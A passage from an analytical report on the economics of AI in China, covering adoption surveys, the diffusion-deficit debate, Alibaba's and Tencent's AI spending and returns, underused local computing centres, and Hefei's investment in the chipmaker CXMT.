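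The same confusion affects the figures for the most advanced factories. CGTN (2026) reports that AI agents cover more than 70% of "business scenarios" in pioneer-level factories, of which there are only about 15. In Xinhua's article this became 70% of "operations", which sounds more like 70% of the work. CAICT puts the share of scenarios at 45% to 70% in leading companies, but adds that most uses are local tasks, such as inspecting products and predicting measurements, and that AI has not yet changed how these companies organise production. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and generally promotes industrial AI, so I give that admission some weight.

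International surveys are no easier to interpret. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington research institute, compares three of them.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use, in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
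| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is ahead in one survey, level in another and well behind in the third. The surveys measure different things, so all three could be right. An organisation might count as a user if one department has a chatbot, even if most of its staff never use it. In the SAS survey, China had a large lead in using generative AI, but American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. In the McKinsey survey, 25% of people in Greater China regularly used AI for work, compared with 15% in North America, while North Americans were more likely to use it both at work and at home.

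All three surveys measure use, and a company can use AI without making money from it. The closest Chinese evidence on results is a 2022 survey of executives at state-owned companies, cited by Trivium China. Only 4.5% said their digital transformation was meeting expectations. However, the question covered all kinds of digital technology, and the survey predates most generative AI. A profitable project might also fall short of expectations that were too high.

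A better survey would ask each company how much money and staff time it spent on its AI system, how its cost per product changed, and whether it would pay for the system again without a subsidy. It would also include companies that gave up on AI, since they are the most likely to have lost money.

### Why 70% penetration need not raise productivity

Like the surveys, the AI Plus target of 70% penetration by 2027 doesn't measure how much each adopter saves. If 70 of 100 equally large companies bought an AI assistant that cut each one's costs by 0.1%, total costs across the 100 would fall by 0.07%. If only ten adopted AI but each redesigned its production and cut its costs by 5%, total costs would fall by 0.5%, about seven times as much, even though adoption would be 60 percentage points below the target.

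The gain could even be zero. A company might use a government voucher to try an AI agent, spend as much time checking the agent's work as the agent saved, and still count as an adopter when the voucher ran out.

Penetration has some use as a measure, since AI cannot help companies that do not have it. It is also much easier to count than productivity, and Trivium China notes that economists have no agreed way to measure how much AI contributes to growth. But officials who must meet the target will find it easier to add users than to make existing users more productive.

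### Does China spread technology badly?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through its economy. If he is right, China could have excellent AI models and showcase factories and still get little growth from them.

Ding gives two main reasons, which Trivium China summarises. First, a technology with many uses has to reach small and medium-sized businesses in a wide range of industries. These businesses know their own problems better than planners do, so Ding thinks markets spread such technologies faster and more efficiently than a government can. Second, China trains its best AI researchers well but lacks strong institutions for training the ordinary engineers who would adapt AI to a bottling plant or a warehouse.

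Trivium partly agrees, and adds that in the 2022 survey, 60% of executives at state-owned companies said their companies were at an early stage, with digital technology affecting only an isolated unit or process. Yet Beijing wants these companies to lead the adoption of AI. CAICT says that factories have machines of many ages, closed control systems and incompatible data, and that most of the data cannot be used to train AI without further work. It expects the conversion to be slow and expensive. CSIS adds that Chinese companies use relatively little cloud computing, which makes it harder to upgrade software across many sites.

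The evidence on small businesses is thinner, partly because official figures leave them out. Mao's figure of one third covers large manufacturers, and the national smart factory programme admits only industrial companies above a minimum size. Chongqing's minimum of 5 million yuan, or half that in its poorer districts, would be too much for many workshops. Small firms are probably not ahead of large ones in uses that need expensive equipment, though they may be quick to adopt cheap chatbots.

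There is also evidence against Ding. CSIS counts 2,027,200 industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than five times the American total. China's lead per worker is smaller because it has many more factory workers, but a country that was generally bad at spreading technology would not have installed two million robots. Trivium notes that digital payments and online platforms also spread quickly among Chinese consumers. We can't infer much from either example about office software or AI agents, and Trivium expects industry to adopt AI more slowly than consumers do.

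Chen and Rithmire's case study of the robot maker UBTECH is in effect another reply to Ding, since it suggests that a city government can speed up diffusion by investing directly. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports in its summary of their paper that UBTECH made its first Walker S2 humanoid in June 2025 and its thousandth that December, at a plant in Liuzhou, whose government had invested 200 million yuan in the company. That increase in production is impressive, but Ding's argument is about whether ordinary companies can use such machines profitably. Chen and Rithmire also acknowledge that AI deployment remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai.

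Baosteel is a better counterexample because it is a state-owned company that uses AI in its main business. Its managers plan to copy proven uses of AI from the Baoshan works in Shanghai to other sites, including Meishan and Qingshan. But Baosteel is China's most profitable steelmaker and can afford its own chips and engineers, so its success would not show that an ordinary steelworks could do the same.

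Ding's point about engineers may matter less as AI agents improve. An agent that can write and test software could help connect a factory's systems, and a small company could rent it instead of hiring a specialist. It could do much less for a workshop whose machines record no data, because someone would first have to buy and fit the sensors.

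## Company accounts: what builders of AI spend and earn

China's largest listed AI companies do not yet make a profit on AI overall. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, makes money by renting out computing power but loses more on its models and apps. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, reported a fall in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, but would have reported a rise without its new AI products. Both companies expect their finances to improve in 2028. In May 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast break-even in 2028 and a 52% return by 2030, which is far higher than Alibaba's targets imply.

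### What a 52% return would require

Return on invested capital is a company's yearly operating profit after tax, divided by the money tied up in the business:

return on invested capital = after-tax operating profit ÷ invested capital

Unlike the simpler return used above for factories, it accounts for depreciation, the value equipment loses each year as it wears out or becomes obsolete.

Suppose a cloud company spends 100 million yuan on servers that last five years. Customers pay 60 million yuan a year to use them, and running costs take 27 million. The remaining 33 million a year lets the company recover the purchase price in about three years. But the servers also lose 20 million yuan of value a year, so the operating profit is 13 million, or about 10 million after 25% tax. That is a return of about 10% on the purchase price. Analysts often divide by the servers' current book value instead,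 which averages 50 million yuan over the five years and gives an average return of about 20%.

To earn 52% a year on their original cost, the servers would have to bring in about 89 million yuan a year after running costs, which would recover that cost in 13 months. On the book-value measure, they would have to bring in about 55 million yuan a year, which would recover the cost in 22 months.

Morgan Stanley attributes its forecast to China's low-cost approach and an expected rise in use by businesses. The full report is for clients, and the public summary does not specify which companies' investments the forecast counts, how it measures capital, or whether "break even" means earning back past spending or only covering each year's costs.

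The 52% return looks very high beside Morgan Stanley's own forecast that China's core AI market will be worth $140 billion by 2030. J.P. Morgan Private Bank projected that Chinese companies would spend $70 billion on AI and cloud equipment in 2026 alone, according to finews.asia's *J.P. Morgan PB*. If they had $200 billion invested by 2030, about three years' spending at that pace, a 52% return would be $104 billion of after-tax profit, or nearly three quarters of the core market. Morgan Stanley's market forecast rises to $1.4 trillion with related sectors such as infrastructure and component suppliers. The bank may have counted some of those sectors' profits in the 52%, but companies in those sectors have to invest too.

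### Alibaba's cloud and apps

The table shows how quickly spending has risen. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates, minus what it pays for equipment and other long-lived assets.

| July to September, billions of yuan | Alibaba 2025 | Alibaba 2026 | Tencent 2025 | Tencent 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 247.8 | 271.5 | 192.9 | 207.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 31.5 | 50.5 | 13.0 | 81.4 |
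| Free cash flow | −21.8 | −34.5 | 58.5 | −69.1 |

Alibaba's accounts are more informative about AI because the company reports its cloud business separately from its models and apps. Cloud revenue grew 53% to 61.0 billion yuan, as 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. AI products brought in 17.9 billion of this. Their revenue has at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row, so they supplied at least 42% of the cloud business's growth. That share depends on which products Alibaba counts as AI, and customers who come for AI may also buy ordinary storage.

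Alibaba's cloud business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, more than twice as much as a year earlier. That was 14.5% of the cloud business's revenue, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*, up from 12% in Alibaba's June-quarter results.

The division that develops Alibaba's Qwen models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Together, it and the cloud business lost about 1.7 billion yuan, compared with a loss of roughly 8 billion in the previous quarter and a profit of about half a billion a year earlier. The combined figure is the better guide to whether AI pays, because the cloud business sells computing to other parts of Alibaba, so some of its income can be the other division's expense.

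Alibaba attributes the apps' larger losses partly to the cost of running its models. Every question to an AI app requires extra computing, and long tasks require the most, so heavier use can increase the losses. Extra use adds little to the cost of running an ordinary website.

Alibaba's cloud business alone earns a return of roughly 11% on investment. At the latest quarter's pace, it would earn 35 billion yuan a year, or 27 billion after 25% tax. Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025, and the group's capital expenditure from April to September 2026 was 118 billion, for a total of about 238 billion. That total leaves out the six months in between and everything before October 2024, so the true return is probably lower. But many of the newest servers have barely begun to bring in revenue.

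Alibaba's own targets also imply a return well below 52%. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants more than $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a 20% profit margin. That would be $20 billion of profit, or $15 billion after tax. Alibaba originally planned to invest more than 380 billion yuan, about $57 billion, over three years. If that were all its capital in use in 2030, the return would be about 26%. Alibaba will probably have much more capital in use by then, because it will need to keep buying servers to reach the revenue target and replace old ones.

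饶 reports that Wu expects AI computing to pay for itself within three years, but also expects Alibaba's overall cash flow to stay negative until the second half of 2028. Both could be true, because fast-growing companies often run short of cash even when every purchase is profitable. If a company buys servers for 60 million yuan one year and 100 million the next, and each batch earns back a third of its cost in each following year, the company takes in 20 million in the second year and spends 100 million.

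For the same reason, positive cash flow in 2028 would not show that the AI investment had paid off. Alibaba could achieve it by buying fewer servers, and its shopping businesses already make an adjusted profit of nearly 39 billion yuan a quarter. The group's net profit is an even worse guide. It roughly tripled to 64.5 billion yuan in the latest quarter, but interest and investments contributed 73.3 billion, mainly through gains in the value of shareholdings.

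东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) attributes the 60% increase partly to more expensive chip components, faster expansion and the timing of purchases. Because component prices rose, some of the extra spending did not buy more computing power. Cash outflows were larger than in the same quarter of 2025, mainly because of cloud infrastructure, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴第二财季资本开支同比增长60% 自由现金流净流出扩大至345亿元* (2026). In August, Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares to help pay for AI.

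### Tencent's new AI products

Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was more than six times as high as a year earlier, but the comparison exaggerates the trend. At that time, a limited supply of AI chips had led Tencent to expect to spend less in 2025 than it had planned, though still more than in 2024, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Over the first nine months of 2026, capital expenditure rose 179% to 166.2 billion yuan, according to Tencent's third-quarter results.

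In the same results, Tencent reported an adjusted operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan, down 6%. Without new AI products, it would have been 83.3 billion, up 8%. These products are mainly the Hy models, the Yuanbao chatbot, the work assistant WorkBuddy, the programming tool CodeBuddy and an assistant called Xiaowei. They therefore reduced Tencent's profit by about 15 billion yuan in three months. The growth rates imply that the reduction was about 10 billion in the previous quarter and between 4 and 5 billion a year earlier.

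Profits do not yet reflect the full cost of the new equipment, because companies spread that cost over the equipment's life. If everything Tencent bought in the first nine months of 2026 lasts five years, the equipment will add about 8 billion yuan of depreciation to each full quarter. The accounts already include some of that depreciation, but not the part for servers that are not yet in use.

Cash flow, on the other hand, makes Tencent's position look worse than it is. 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, reports that operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan of cash after large advance payments for computing power. Tencent then paid 65.1 billion for capital expenditure and smaller amounts for media content and leases. Tencent executive James Mitchell says in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) that these payments will decline now that the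 company has secured long-term contracts. Even so, Tencent had 102.4 billion yuan more cash than debt in September 2025 and 13.7 billion more debt than cash a year later.

Tencent also benefits from AI in ways not counted in the 15 billion yuan loss on its new AI products. The company attributes part of its 19% growth in advertising revenue to AI that chooses and places advertisements more effectively. Gross profit from advertising rose by 2.0 billion yuan, even after higher AI running costs and spending on short dramas. If AI produced that whole increase, the extra profit would offset about 13% of the loss. Cloud revenue also grew 35%, partly because of demand for AI.

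Tencent expects to keep spending at about its present rate through 2027 and to see much better results from 2028. Its president, Martin Lau, says that by then most of the infrastructure will be in place, equipment should be cheaper, and the same machines will produce more because computing efficiency is doubling every year. But competitors that wait until 2028 could buy cheaper machines and run equally efficient software on them, which would allow them to undercut Tencent.

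The forecasts from Alibaba and Tencent make Morgan Stanley's break-even date look plausible, at least if breaking even means only covering each year's costs. They give much less support to a 52% return just two years later.

### Why popular models bring in little money

Chinese developers can charge low prices partly because they have learned to run models cheaply. Chan describes several methods. A "mixture of experts" model saves computing by using only some of its parts for each piece of text. Developers also store the numbers inside a model less precisely. A number stored in 4 bits takes a quarter of the memory of one stored in 16, although extreme compression can make a model less accurate. American companies use these methods too, so the methods are unlikely to give Chinese developers a lasting cost advantage.

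Releasing a model with open weights makes it harder to charge for. A developer that charges much more than the cost of computing will lose customers to other companies running the same model. Chan notes that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. If Airbnb runs its own copy, Alibaba earns nothing directly from that use. American companies keep most of their best models closed, and Chan says they earn far more from model use as a result.

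Chinese customers also pay little for software. Lau said that WorkBuddy's sales over the latest seven days were equivalent to more than $500 million a year, over twice the revenue of Tencent Meeting, the company's video-call service. That suggests Tencent Meeting earns only around $250 million a year in a country of 1.4 billion people.

WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users, who together use over 100 trillion tokens a day. Its revenue works out at roughly $50 a year per daily user, or about one yuan for every 11 million tokens. These estimates are rough because Tencent gives only minimum figures and some users pay nothing. But they show why AI companies in China can have enormous use and still earn little revenue.

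Customers may also be reluctant because the products are not good enough. 饶 reports that several online merchants were disappointed with the AI tools they had tried. The images could be distorted, the merchants could not use some of the generated material without changing it, and they saw little reason to keep paying for extra features.

Computing power is easier to charge for because it is scarce. Alibaba's cloud profit margin is rising. Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, said its cloud margin had also improved, partly because the company had devoted more computing power to renting out chips and selling access to models. Specialist model companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax are in a harder position because they have no games or shopping business to cover their losses.

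### How a price cut can help the economy

A company can lose money by cutting prices and still make the country better off. Suppose a developer cuts its price from 10 yuan to 4 yuan per million tokens, and running the model costs 2 yuan per million both before and after the cut. The table uses invented figures for one day.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | 10 yuan | 4 yuan |
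| Use, in millions of tokens | 100 | 200 |
| Revenue | 1,000 yuan | 800 yuan |
| Running costs | 200 yuan | 400 yuan |
| Left for the developer | 800 yuan | 400 yuan |

Usage doubles, but the developer has 400 yuan less for research and equipment. Usage would have to quadruple for the developer to keep the original 800 yuan.

Customers gain more than the developer loses. They save 6 yuan per million on the original 100 million tokens, or 600 yuan. They also buy another 100 million tokens, at 4 yuan per million, for jobs that were not worth doing at the old price. If those jobs are worth an average of 7 yuan per million tokens, customers gain another 300 yuan. Their total gain is 900 yuan, so they and the developer are together 500 yuan better off.

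That gain depends on someone continuing to pay for new models. If research and equipment cost the developer 600 yuan a day, its daily profit of 200 yuan before the cut becomes a daily loss of 200 yuan. Alibaba and Tencent can cover such losses for years, but a smaller company might have to raise its prices or close. Much of the benefit of Chinese models that become popular abroad also goes to foreign users.

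### Less investment than in the United States

American companies are investing much more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. J.P. Morgan Private Bank put Chinese spending at 15% to 20% of that of the large American cloud companies, but its $70 billion forecast for China is only 11% of Chan's total. The bank probably used a lower American figure, as companies have repeatedly raised their plans.

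Chinese spending has risen as well. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $20 billion in the third quarter, a rate of nearly $80 billion a year. That is 12% of what the four American companies planned to spend. These figures exclude ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which is a major investor in AI but is not publicly listed.

Optimistically interpreted, China is taking less risk. CSIS describes a Chinese strategy of narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products. Supporters of the strategy hope it will spread productivity gains while avoiding a bubble. The United States has more to lose if AI disappoints. CSIS calculates that without information-processing equipment and software, American GDP would have grown only 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

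But Chinese companies have held back largely because they have had trouble buying advanced chips and because investors value them much less highly than their American competitors. On 2 January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the phone and car maker Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, about 27% of the value of the American chip company Nvidia. CSIS blames the valuation gap partly on industrial policy, because subsidies contribute to involution and investors can't tell how long the support will last. It finds that 34% of industries received support for only one year, while about a quarter received it for more than a decade.

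Tencent's behaviour supports this second interpretation. It cut capital expenditure by 24% in the third quarter of 2025, when chips were hard to get, and said its strategy had not changed. A year later, this spending equalled 39% of its revenue. Tencent probably would not have increased its investment so fast if it had chosen to be cautious.

Limited spending reduces how much Chinese companies can lose, whatever the reason for it. Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments in June 2026, and Tencent remains very profitable, so neither is likely to get into serious trouble even if AI disappoints.

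Chip restrictions may soon hold back investment again. Lau says they have reduced the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies at home and abroad, and that Tencent's next model may take longer as a result. Wu says Alibaba may lower its long-term targets for computing power and investment because governments are changing their rules. If Alibaba invests less, its cash flow will improve sooner, but it will have less computing power to sell. Wu expects cloud revenue to grow 30% to 45% next year, after growing 53% in the latest quarter.

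## Public records: local government spending on AI

Chinese local governments have borrowed money and paid subsidies to build computing centres, partly because they hope AI will replace the revenue that land once brought in. Many of these centres probably won't earn back their cost. Those with the best chips and experienced operators are full, while many that belong to cities and counties are largely idle. Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, has made an enormous paper profit from the AI boom, but the profit came from a stake it bought in a memory-chip maker ten years ago.

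### Why cities turned from land to AI

Land sales added 2.4% of GDP to government finances in 2020 and only 0.7% in 2025, according to the IMF. These figures are smaller than the land income given earlier, probably because they subtract what cities spend on compensating residents and preparing plots. The fall of 1.7% of GDP was worth about 2.4 trillion yuan in 2025. That is nearly twice Rhodium's figure for the AI industry's total output and investment, so even a 100% tax on the industry would not replace the lost income.

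Many local governments nevertheless see AI infrastructure as the successor to property, according to the economist Sheng Songcheng and two co-authors (Sheng, Wang and Long, 2026, *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*). A computing centre is a large construction project, which local officials know how to organise, and Beijing has named AI a priority. A centre also produces quick results on paper, because officials can meet all their local targets before it has any customers. According to 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), those targets are for money invested, server racks and theoretical computing speed, whereas companies care about the hourly price of a chip and the cost of running a model.

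Cities subsidise computing for reasons besides lost land revenue. Shanghai and Shenzhen do so even though they depended less on land than most cities. Sheng and colleagues do not test whether the cities that lost the most land revenue built the most centres.

### Cash from land and cash from computing

Under land finance, a city borrowed to prepare a plot and repaid the loan by selling the plot to a developer. The hope with AI is that a city can borrow to build a computing centre, attract companies with cheap computing and collect tax from them.

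The table compares the two with invented figures, in millions of yuan. The city borrows 500 million at 3% interest in each case. It sells the land after a year. The computing equipment lasts five years, would bring in 250 million a year if customers used all of it, and costs 40 million a year to run.

| | Land | Computing centre, 70% used | Computing centre, 30% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed and spent | 500 | 500 | 500 |
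| Income from sale or rent | 800 | 875 | 375 |
| Running costs | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Interest | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| Left after repaying the loan | 285 | 100 | −400 |

The centre has to run at 62% of capacity to break even. At 30%, the city would need another 80 million yuan a year in tax to cover the loss. If companies paid 5% of their sales in local taxes, the centre would have to attract companies that would not otherwise have come, with combined sales of 1.6 billion yuan a year.

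That is hard because customers can use a computing centre from a distance, whereas a developer who bought land had to build on it locally. Under a national programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a start-up in Shanghai can train its models in Inner Mongolia, as American Affairs explains. The start-up's staff, offices and most of its taxes stay in Shanghai.

Subsidies can also make a centre's income look better than it is. Cities' computing vouchers typically cover 30% to 60% of a customer's bill. If a city-owned centre bills a company 10 million yuan and the city pays 4 million of it, only 6 million comes from outside the city government.

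A city that builds a computing centre takes the risk that nobody will want to use it. Land finance left many cities deep in debt, but it brought in cash early, and developers took much of the risk that nobody would want the finished flats.

### How many centres, and who paid

China had nearly 150 AI computing centres operating in November 2024, according to a survey that Sheng and colleagues cite. By June 2026 it had more than 500, with almost 400 more planned or under construction, according to National Data Administration figures that 虎嗅网 reports. The two counts may define a centre differently, but the number has clearly grown fast. In the first quarter of 2025, 128 projects had a total planned investment of more than 430 billion yuan, an average of about 3.4 billion each, according to 虎嗅网's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

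Local governments and their financing companies make up about 35% of the investors. Telecoms operators, cloud companies and specialist firms own many of the other centres, so the national totals don't measure public spending.

Local governments issue "special bonds" for projects that are supposed to earn enough to repay the debt. In December 2024, the central government allowed them to use this money as capital for computing projects, meaning the part the owner has to put up before lenders provide the rest. It also raised the share of a province's special bonds that could go towards project capital from 25% to 30%. A city can therefore borrow the capital for a computing project and then borrow the rest from lenders. Sheng and colleagues do not say how much cities have raised for computing this way.

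### How much capacity is idle

The best national figure comes from CAICT. Chinese centres could have supplied about 3.8 billion hours of AI chip time in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. The research institute of the server maker Inspur puts average use at about 30%.

观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) lists five things that "utilisation" can measure: the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of equipment switched on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a model's training, and how much computing power brings in paid orders. If a customer rents a chip all day but uses it for an hour, the centre earns its full fee while the chip is almost idle.

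One much-quoted claim, that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power is wasted, confuses idle capacity with chips running below their rated speed. It comes from a calculation by Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business. He estimates that chips run at 60% of their rated speed and carry 50% of a full load, which multiply to 30%. By his figures, half the capacity is idle. The rest of the loss occurs because even busy chips rarely reach their rated speed.

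Some centres are in a much worse state. Sheng and colleagues describe one in a western city that was built for about a thousand chips. Less than half its racks held servers, and customers used less than 30% of those servers' capacity, which is under 15% of what the centre was built to supply. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

观察者网 rightly criticises a more dramatic estimate, relayed by J.P. Morgan, that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle, because the estimate mixes AI centres with ordinary ones that host websites and company records. Comparisons with the United States can also mislead. 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, compares China's 36.8% with an expected North American vacancy rate of 1%, but the first figure measures how much customers use the chips and the second measures empty space. China's rack figure, about 58% for data centres of all kinds, would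 make a fairer comparison, though the gap would still be very large.

### Full and empty centres in 2026

Average use of the centres may have risen since 2025, because daily use of Chinese models grew by about 40% between the end of that year and March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026). However, total AI computing capacity also grew by 16% from March to June.

The new demand has not reached every centre. 郭 reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are running at almost full capacity and have already sold the capacity they plan to add, while most centres with lesser-known chips are idle. Customers avoid the lesser-known chips because adapting a model to them is slow and expensive, and good software for them is scarce.

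Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing power but only about 11% of the demand. Training a model can take weeks, so a short network delay hardly affects it, but a self-driving car needs an answer within milliseconds. Many western centres were designed for training and storage, but demand has shifted towards running finished models.

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, shows that a remote data centre can attract customers. It has cheap electricity and is fairly close to Beijing, and its customers include Alibaba, Huawei and Apple. 虎嗅网 says its capacity has grown from 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 12.5, but the second figure includes planned data centres, so the real increase is smaller.

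Ownership makes a large difference to profits. The three state telecoms operators make money on computing overall, while local state-owned platforms are among the main owners of idle capacity. Among centres with around a thousand chips, the leading ones run at 60% to 85% of capacity, and most state-owned or western ones at 25% to 45%. In the invented example above, a centre running at 25% to 45% would lose money every year once the city counted the cost of the equipment.

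The largest centres, with ten thousand chips or more, usually need six to eight years to earn back their cost, and they can do so only if the chips last long enough. Sheng and colleagues expect AI equipment to lose its value within three to five years, while 郭 says some top-end chips are still worth 70% of their original price after five years. They could both be right, because demand is strong for good chips and weak for others, so a city that bought an unpopular brand has the least time to recover its money.

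### Why a computing centre is a poor substitute for property

*For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate*, a Caixin commentary from September 2026, calls the hoped-for loop of investment, growth and tax revenue a mirage. It argues that AI and property differ fundamentally in the jobs they create, the consumption they encourage and their financial sustainability. Sheng and colleagues made the same case in more detail a few days earlier.

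Property and its suppliers once employed tens of millions of people. A centre with a thousand chips needs a few dozen people to run it, and if each of the 500 centres employed 50, they would employ 25,000 in total. Building the centres and making their equipment takes many more workers, but a city keeps few of those jobs if the servers come from elsewhere.

People who buy a flat also buy furniture, appliances and often a car, so housing brings local shops business that data centres don't. Cities and companies could also borrow against land, which everyone expected to keep its value. A five-year-old chip is much worse security for a loan than land, at least without the present chip shortage.

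These are strong arguments against building data centres to revive a local economy, but weaker ones against AI Plus, because a steelworks can use AI to save energy even if its city owns no chips. Sheng and colleagues accept this and want governments to shift some of their support from hardware to uses of AI.

Their suggestion that cities spend computing subsidies on consumers instead would achieve little, because the 100 million yuan they cite for Beijing is less than 5 yuan per resident. Building centres costs far more than these subsidies, so stopping unnecessary construction would save much more money.

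They also propose an alert system. A region using less than 40% of its computing power would get a yellow warning, and a region using less than 30% would get a red one. Either warning would stop approvals for new centres and reduce the region's special bonds the following year. By CAICT's figure, China as a whole would have had a yellow warning in 2025.

### Hefei's stake in a chipmaker

Hefei has the best claim to have made public investment in technology pay. Since 2008 its government has rescued promising companies that were losing money and bought shares in new industries, often before private investors would. The city has invested more than 220 billion yuan of state capital this way, according to *How China’s ‘Hefei model’ spawned a chipmaker’s multibillion-dollar IPO plan* (Cao, 2026).

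Hefei's most successful investment is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes the memory chips that AI servers need in large numbers. Private investors thought the business too risky in 2016, when a few foreign companies such as Samsung dominated it. Hefei took 80% of the first phase of a 150-billion-yuan factory project. CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, and its shares rose nearly 470% on their debut, according to CNA's *Chipmaker CXMT vaults to top of China's valuation* (2026).

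State investors linked to Hefei now hold shares worth more than 1 trillion yuan, according to The Standard's *Hefei's boom reveals limits of China's state-led manufacturing push* (2026). China Money Network's *Chinese Province Sees $248 Billion Windfall from CXMT Listing* (2026) values the 40% stake in CXMT held by Anhui investors, including Hefei's, at about 1.3 trillion yuan just after the listing. The "$248 billion" in its headline appears to be in Singapore dollars, which would make it about US$194 billion.

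The Standard reports that the listing raised the value of Hefei's stake more than fivefold. That increase seems to be measured from the price at which CXMT sold its shares, not from what Hefei originally paid. As a rough estimate, if Hefei had paid 80% of the whole 150 billion yuan in 2016, it would have spent 120 billion, and a stake worth 1 trillion ten years later would mean a return of about 24% a year. The true return could be higher, since the 80% applied only to the first phase, or lower if the city put in more money later.

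Hefei does not yet have most of this money. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan, according to Cheng (2026) in *China chipmaker CXMT jumps 466% after record-breaking Shanghai IPO*, but that money went to the company. Hefei gets cash only if CXMT pays dividends or the city sells shares, and selling a large part of the stake would push down the price. Even at full value, 1 trillion yuan is less than a quarter of the yearly fall in China's land income since 2021, and Hefei can sell the shares only once.

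Hefei's residents have gained less than its factories. In the first half of 2026, the city's economy grew 6.8%, industrial output 25.6% and exports 51.9%, but retail sales rose only 0.6%. Shopkeepers told reporters that business was getting worse. Fred Neumann, chief Asia economist at HSBC, says this is because high-tech success has not spread to the rest of the economy, especially consumption.

### Why Changchun cannot simply copy Hefei

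The economy of Changchun, a north-eastern city that makes petrol and diesel cars, grew only 1.6% in the same six months, and its industrial output fell 4.4%, according to 中财网's *AI热潮下合肥等城市领跑增长* (2026). Changchun's main industry is shrinking as drivers switch to electric cars, while Hefei makes electric cars as well as memory chips, so the difference does not show that a computing centre would have helped Changchun.

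Hefei also had strong universities, plenty of workers and a place in the prosperous Yangtze River Delta. It invested in CXMT when land income was still rising across China, which probably made it easier to wait ten years for a return. A city starting now has less money and many more competitors.

China's technology cities have grown faster than the rest of the country, but the gap has only a modest effect on national growth. 中财网 reports that Hefei, Shenzhen, Wuhan, Suzhou and similar cities grew 5.6% on average, compared with 4.5% elsewhere, and supplied a fifth of national growth. These figures imply that they make up about 17% of the economy. If they had also grown 4.5%, national growth would have been about 0.2 percentage points lower. Caixin's *AI and Exports Drive China's Widening Regional Economic Divide* (2026) describes a similar split between coastal exporters and provinces that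 rely on traditional industry, but notes that growth slowed from the first quarter in nearly all provinces.

### Government funds and the cost of backing industries

Other governments are trying to invest as Hefei did. The central government has started a 60 billion yuan national AI fund, and provinces usually have to commit their own money to get a share. American Affairs points out that this makes provinces compete for capital and gives their officials a reason to show results. It can also lead a province to back a mediocre company because the national contribution makes the investment look cheap.

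People study the Hefei model because it succeeded, so Hefei's record is a poor guide to what these funds will earn. Suppose ten cities each put 10 billion yuan into a chipmaker. One stake grows to 80 billion and the other nine become worthless. The successful city has eight times what it invested, but the ten together have lost 20 billion. Judging government funds fairly would require the results of all of them, including those that lost everything.

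Louis Kuijs, chief Asia Pacific economist at S&P Global Ratings, warns in The Standard that copying one region's strategy across China would risk duplication and involution. The IMF staff estimates mentioned at the start give an idea of what such duplication might cost. Support for favoured industries, estimated at 4% of GDP, would be about 5.6 trillion yuan in 2025, more than that year's income from land sales. Misdirected labour and capital, estimated to reduce GDP by 2%, would mean another 2.8 trillion yuan in lost output. Both estimates cover many industries besides AI, and Chinese officials dispute the first. The IMF's directors want stronger incentives for local governments to stop overinvesting, and more support for consumption.

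### Beijing's own doubts

In July 2025, Xi Jinping named AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" American Affairs, which quotes the remark, says the official *People's Daily* took it as a call to avoid debt and short-term policies.

A month later, the State Council issued the AI Plus Opinions, in which it asked for the supply of computing power to better match demand. But in the same clause where it asked for better evaluation of state investments in AI, it also asked for more public money, so local officials could cite that clause to justify spending more.

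Cities have not become much more selective in choosing industries. According to a count reported by 虎嗅网, 119 of the 293 cities at the level below provinces mention AI in their new five-year plans, and 257 mention drones and other low-altitude aviation. These cities can't all become centres of the same industry, though some may have good reasons for their choice, and a mention doesn't commit a city to spending anything.

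Official warnings became more specific in 2026. Shi Ke, a member of China's national political advisory body, said that computing centres could become "digital unfinished buildings", a reference to the flats that bankrupt developers abandoned. In June, *算力供给* (2026), an article in 半月谈, a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Party's propaganda department, acknowledged that there were both shortages and idle capacity. The planning agency has tightened its rules for large new centres and is connecting existing ones so that customers can find spare capacity.

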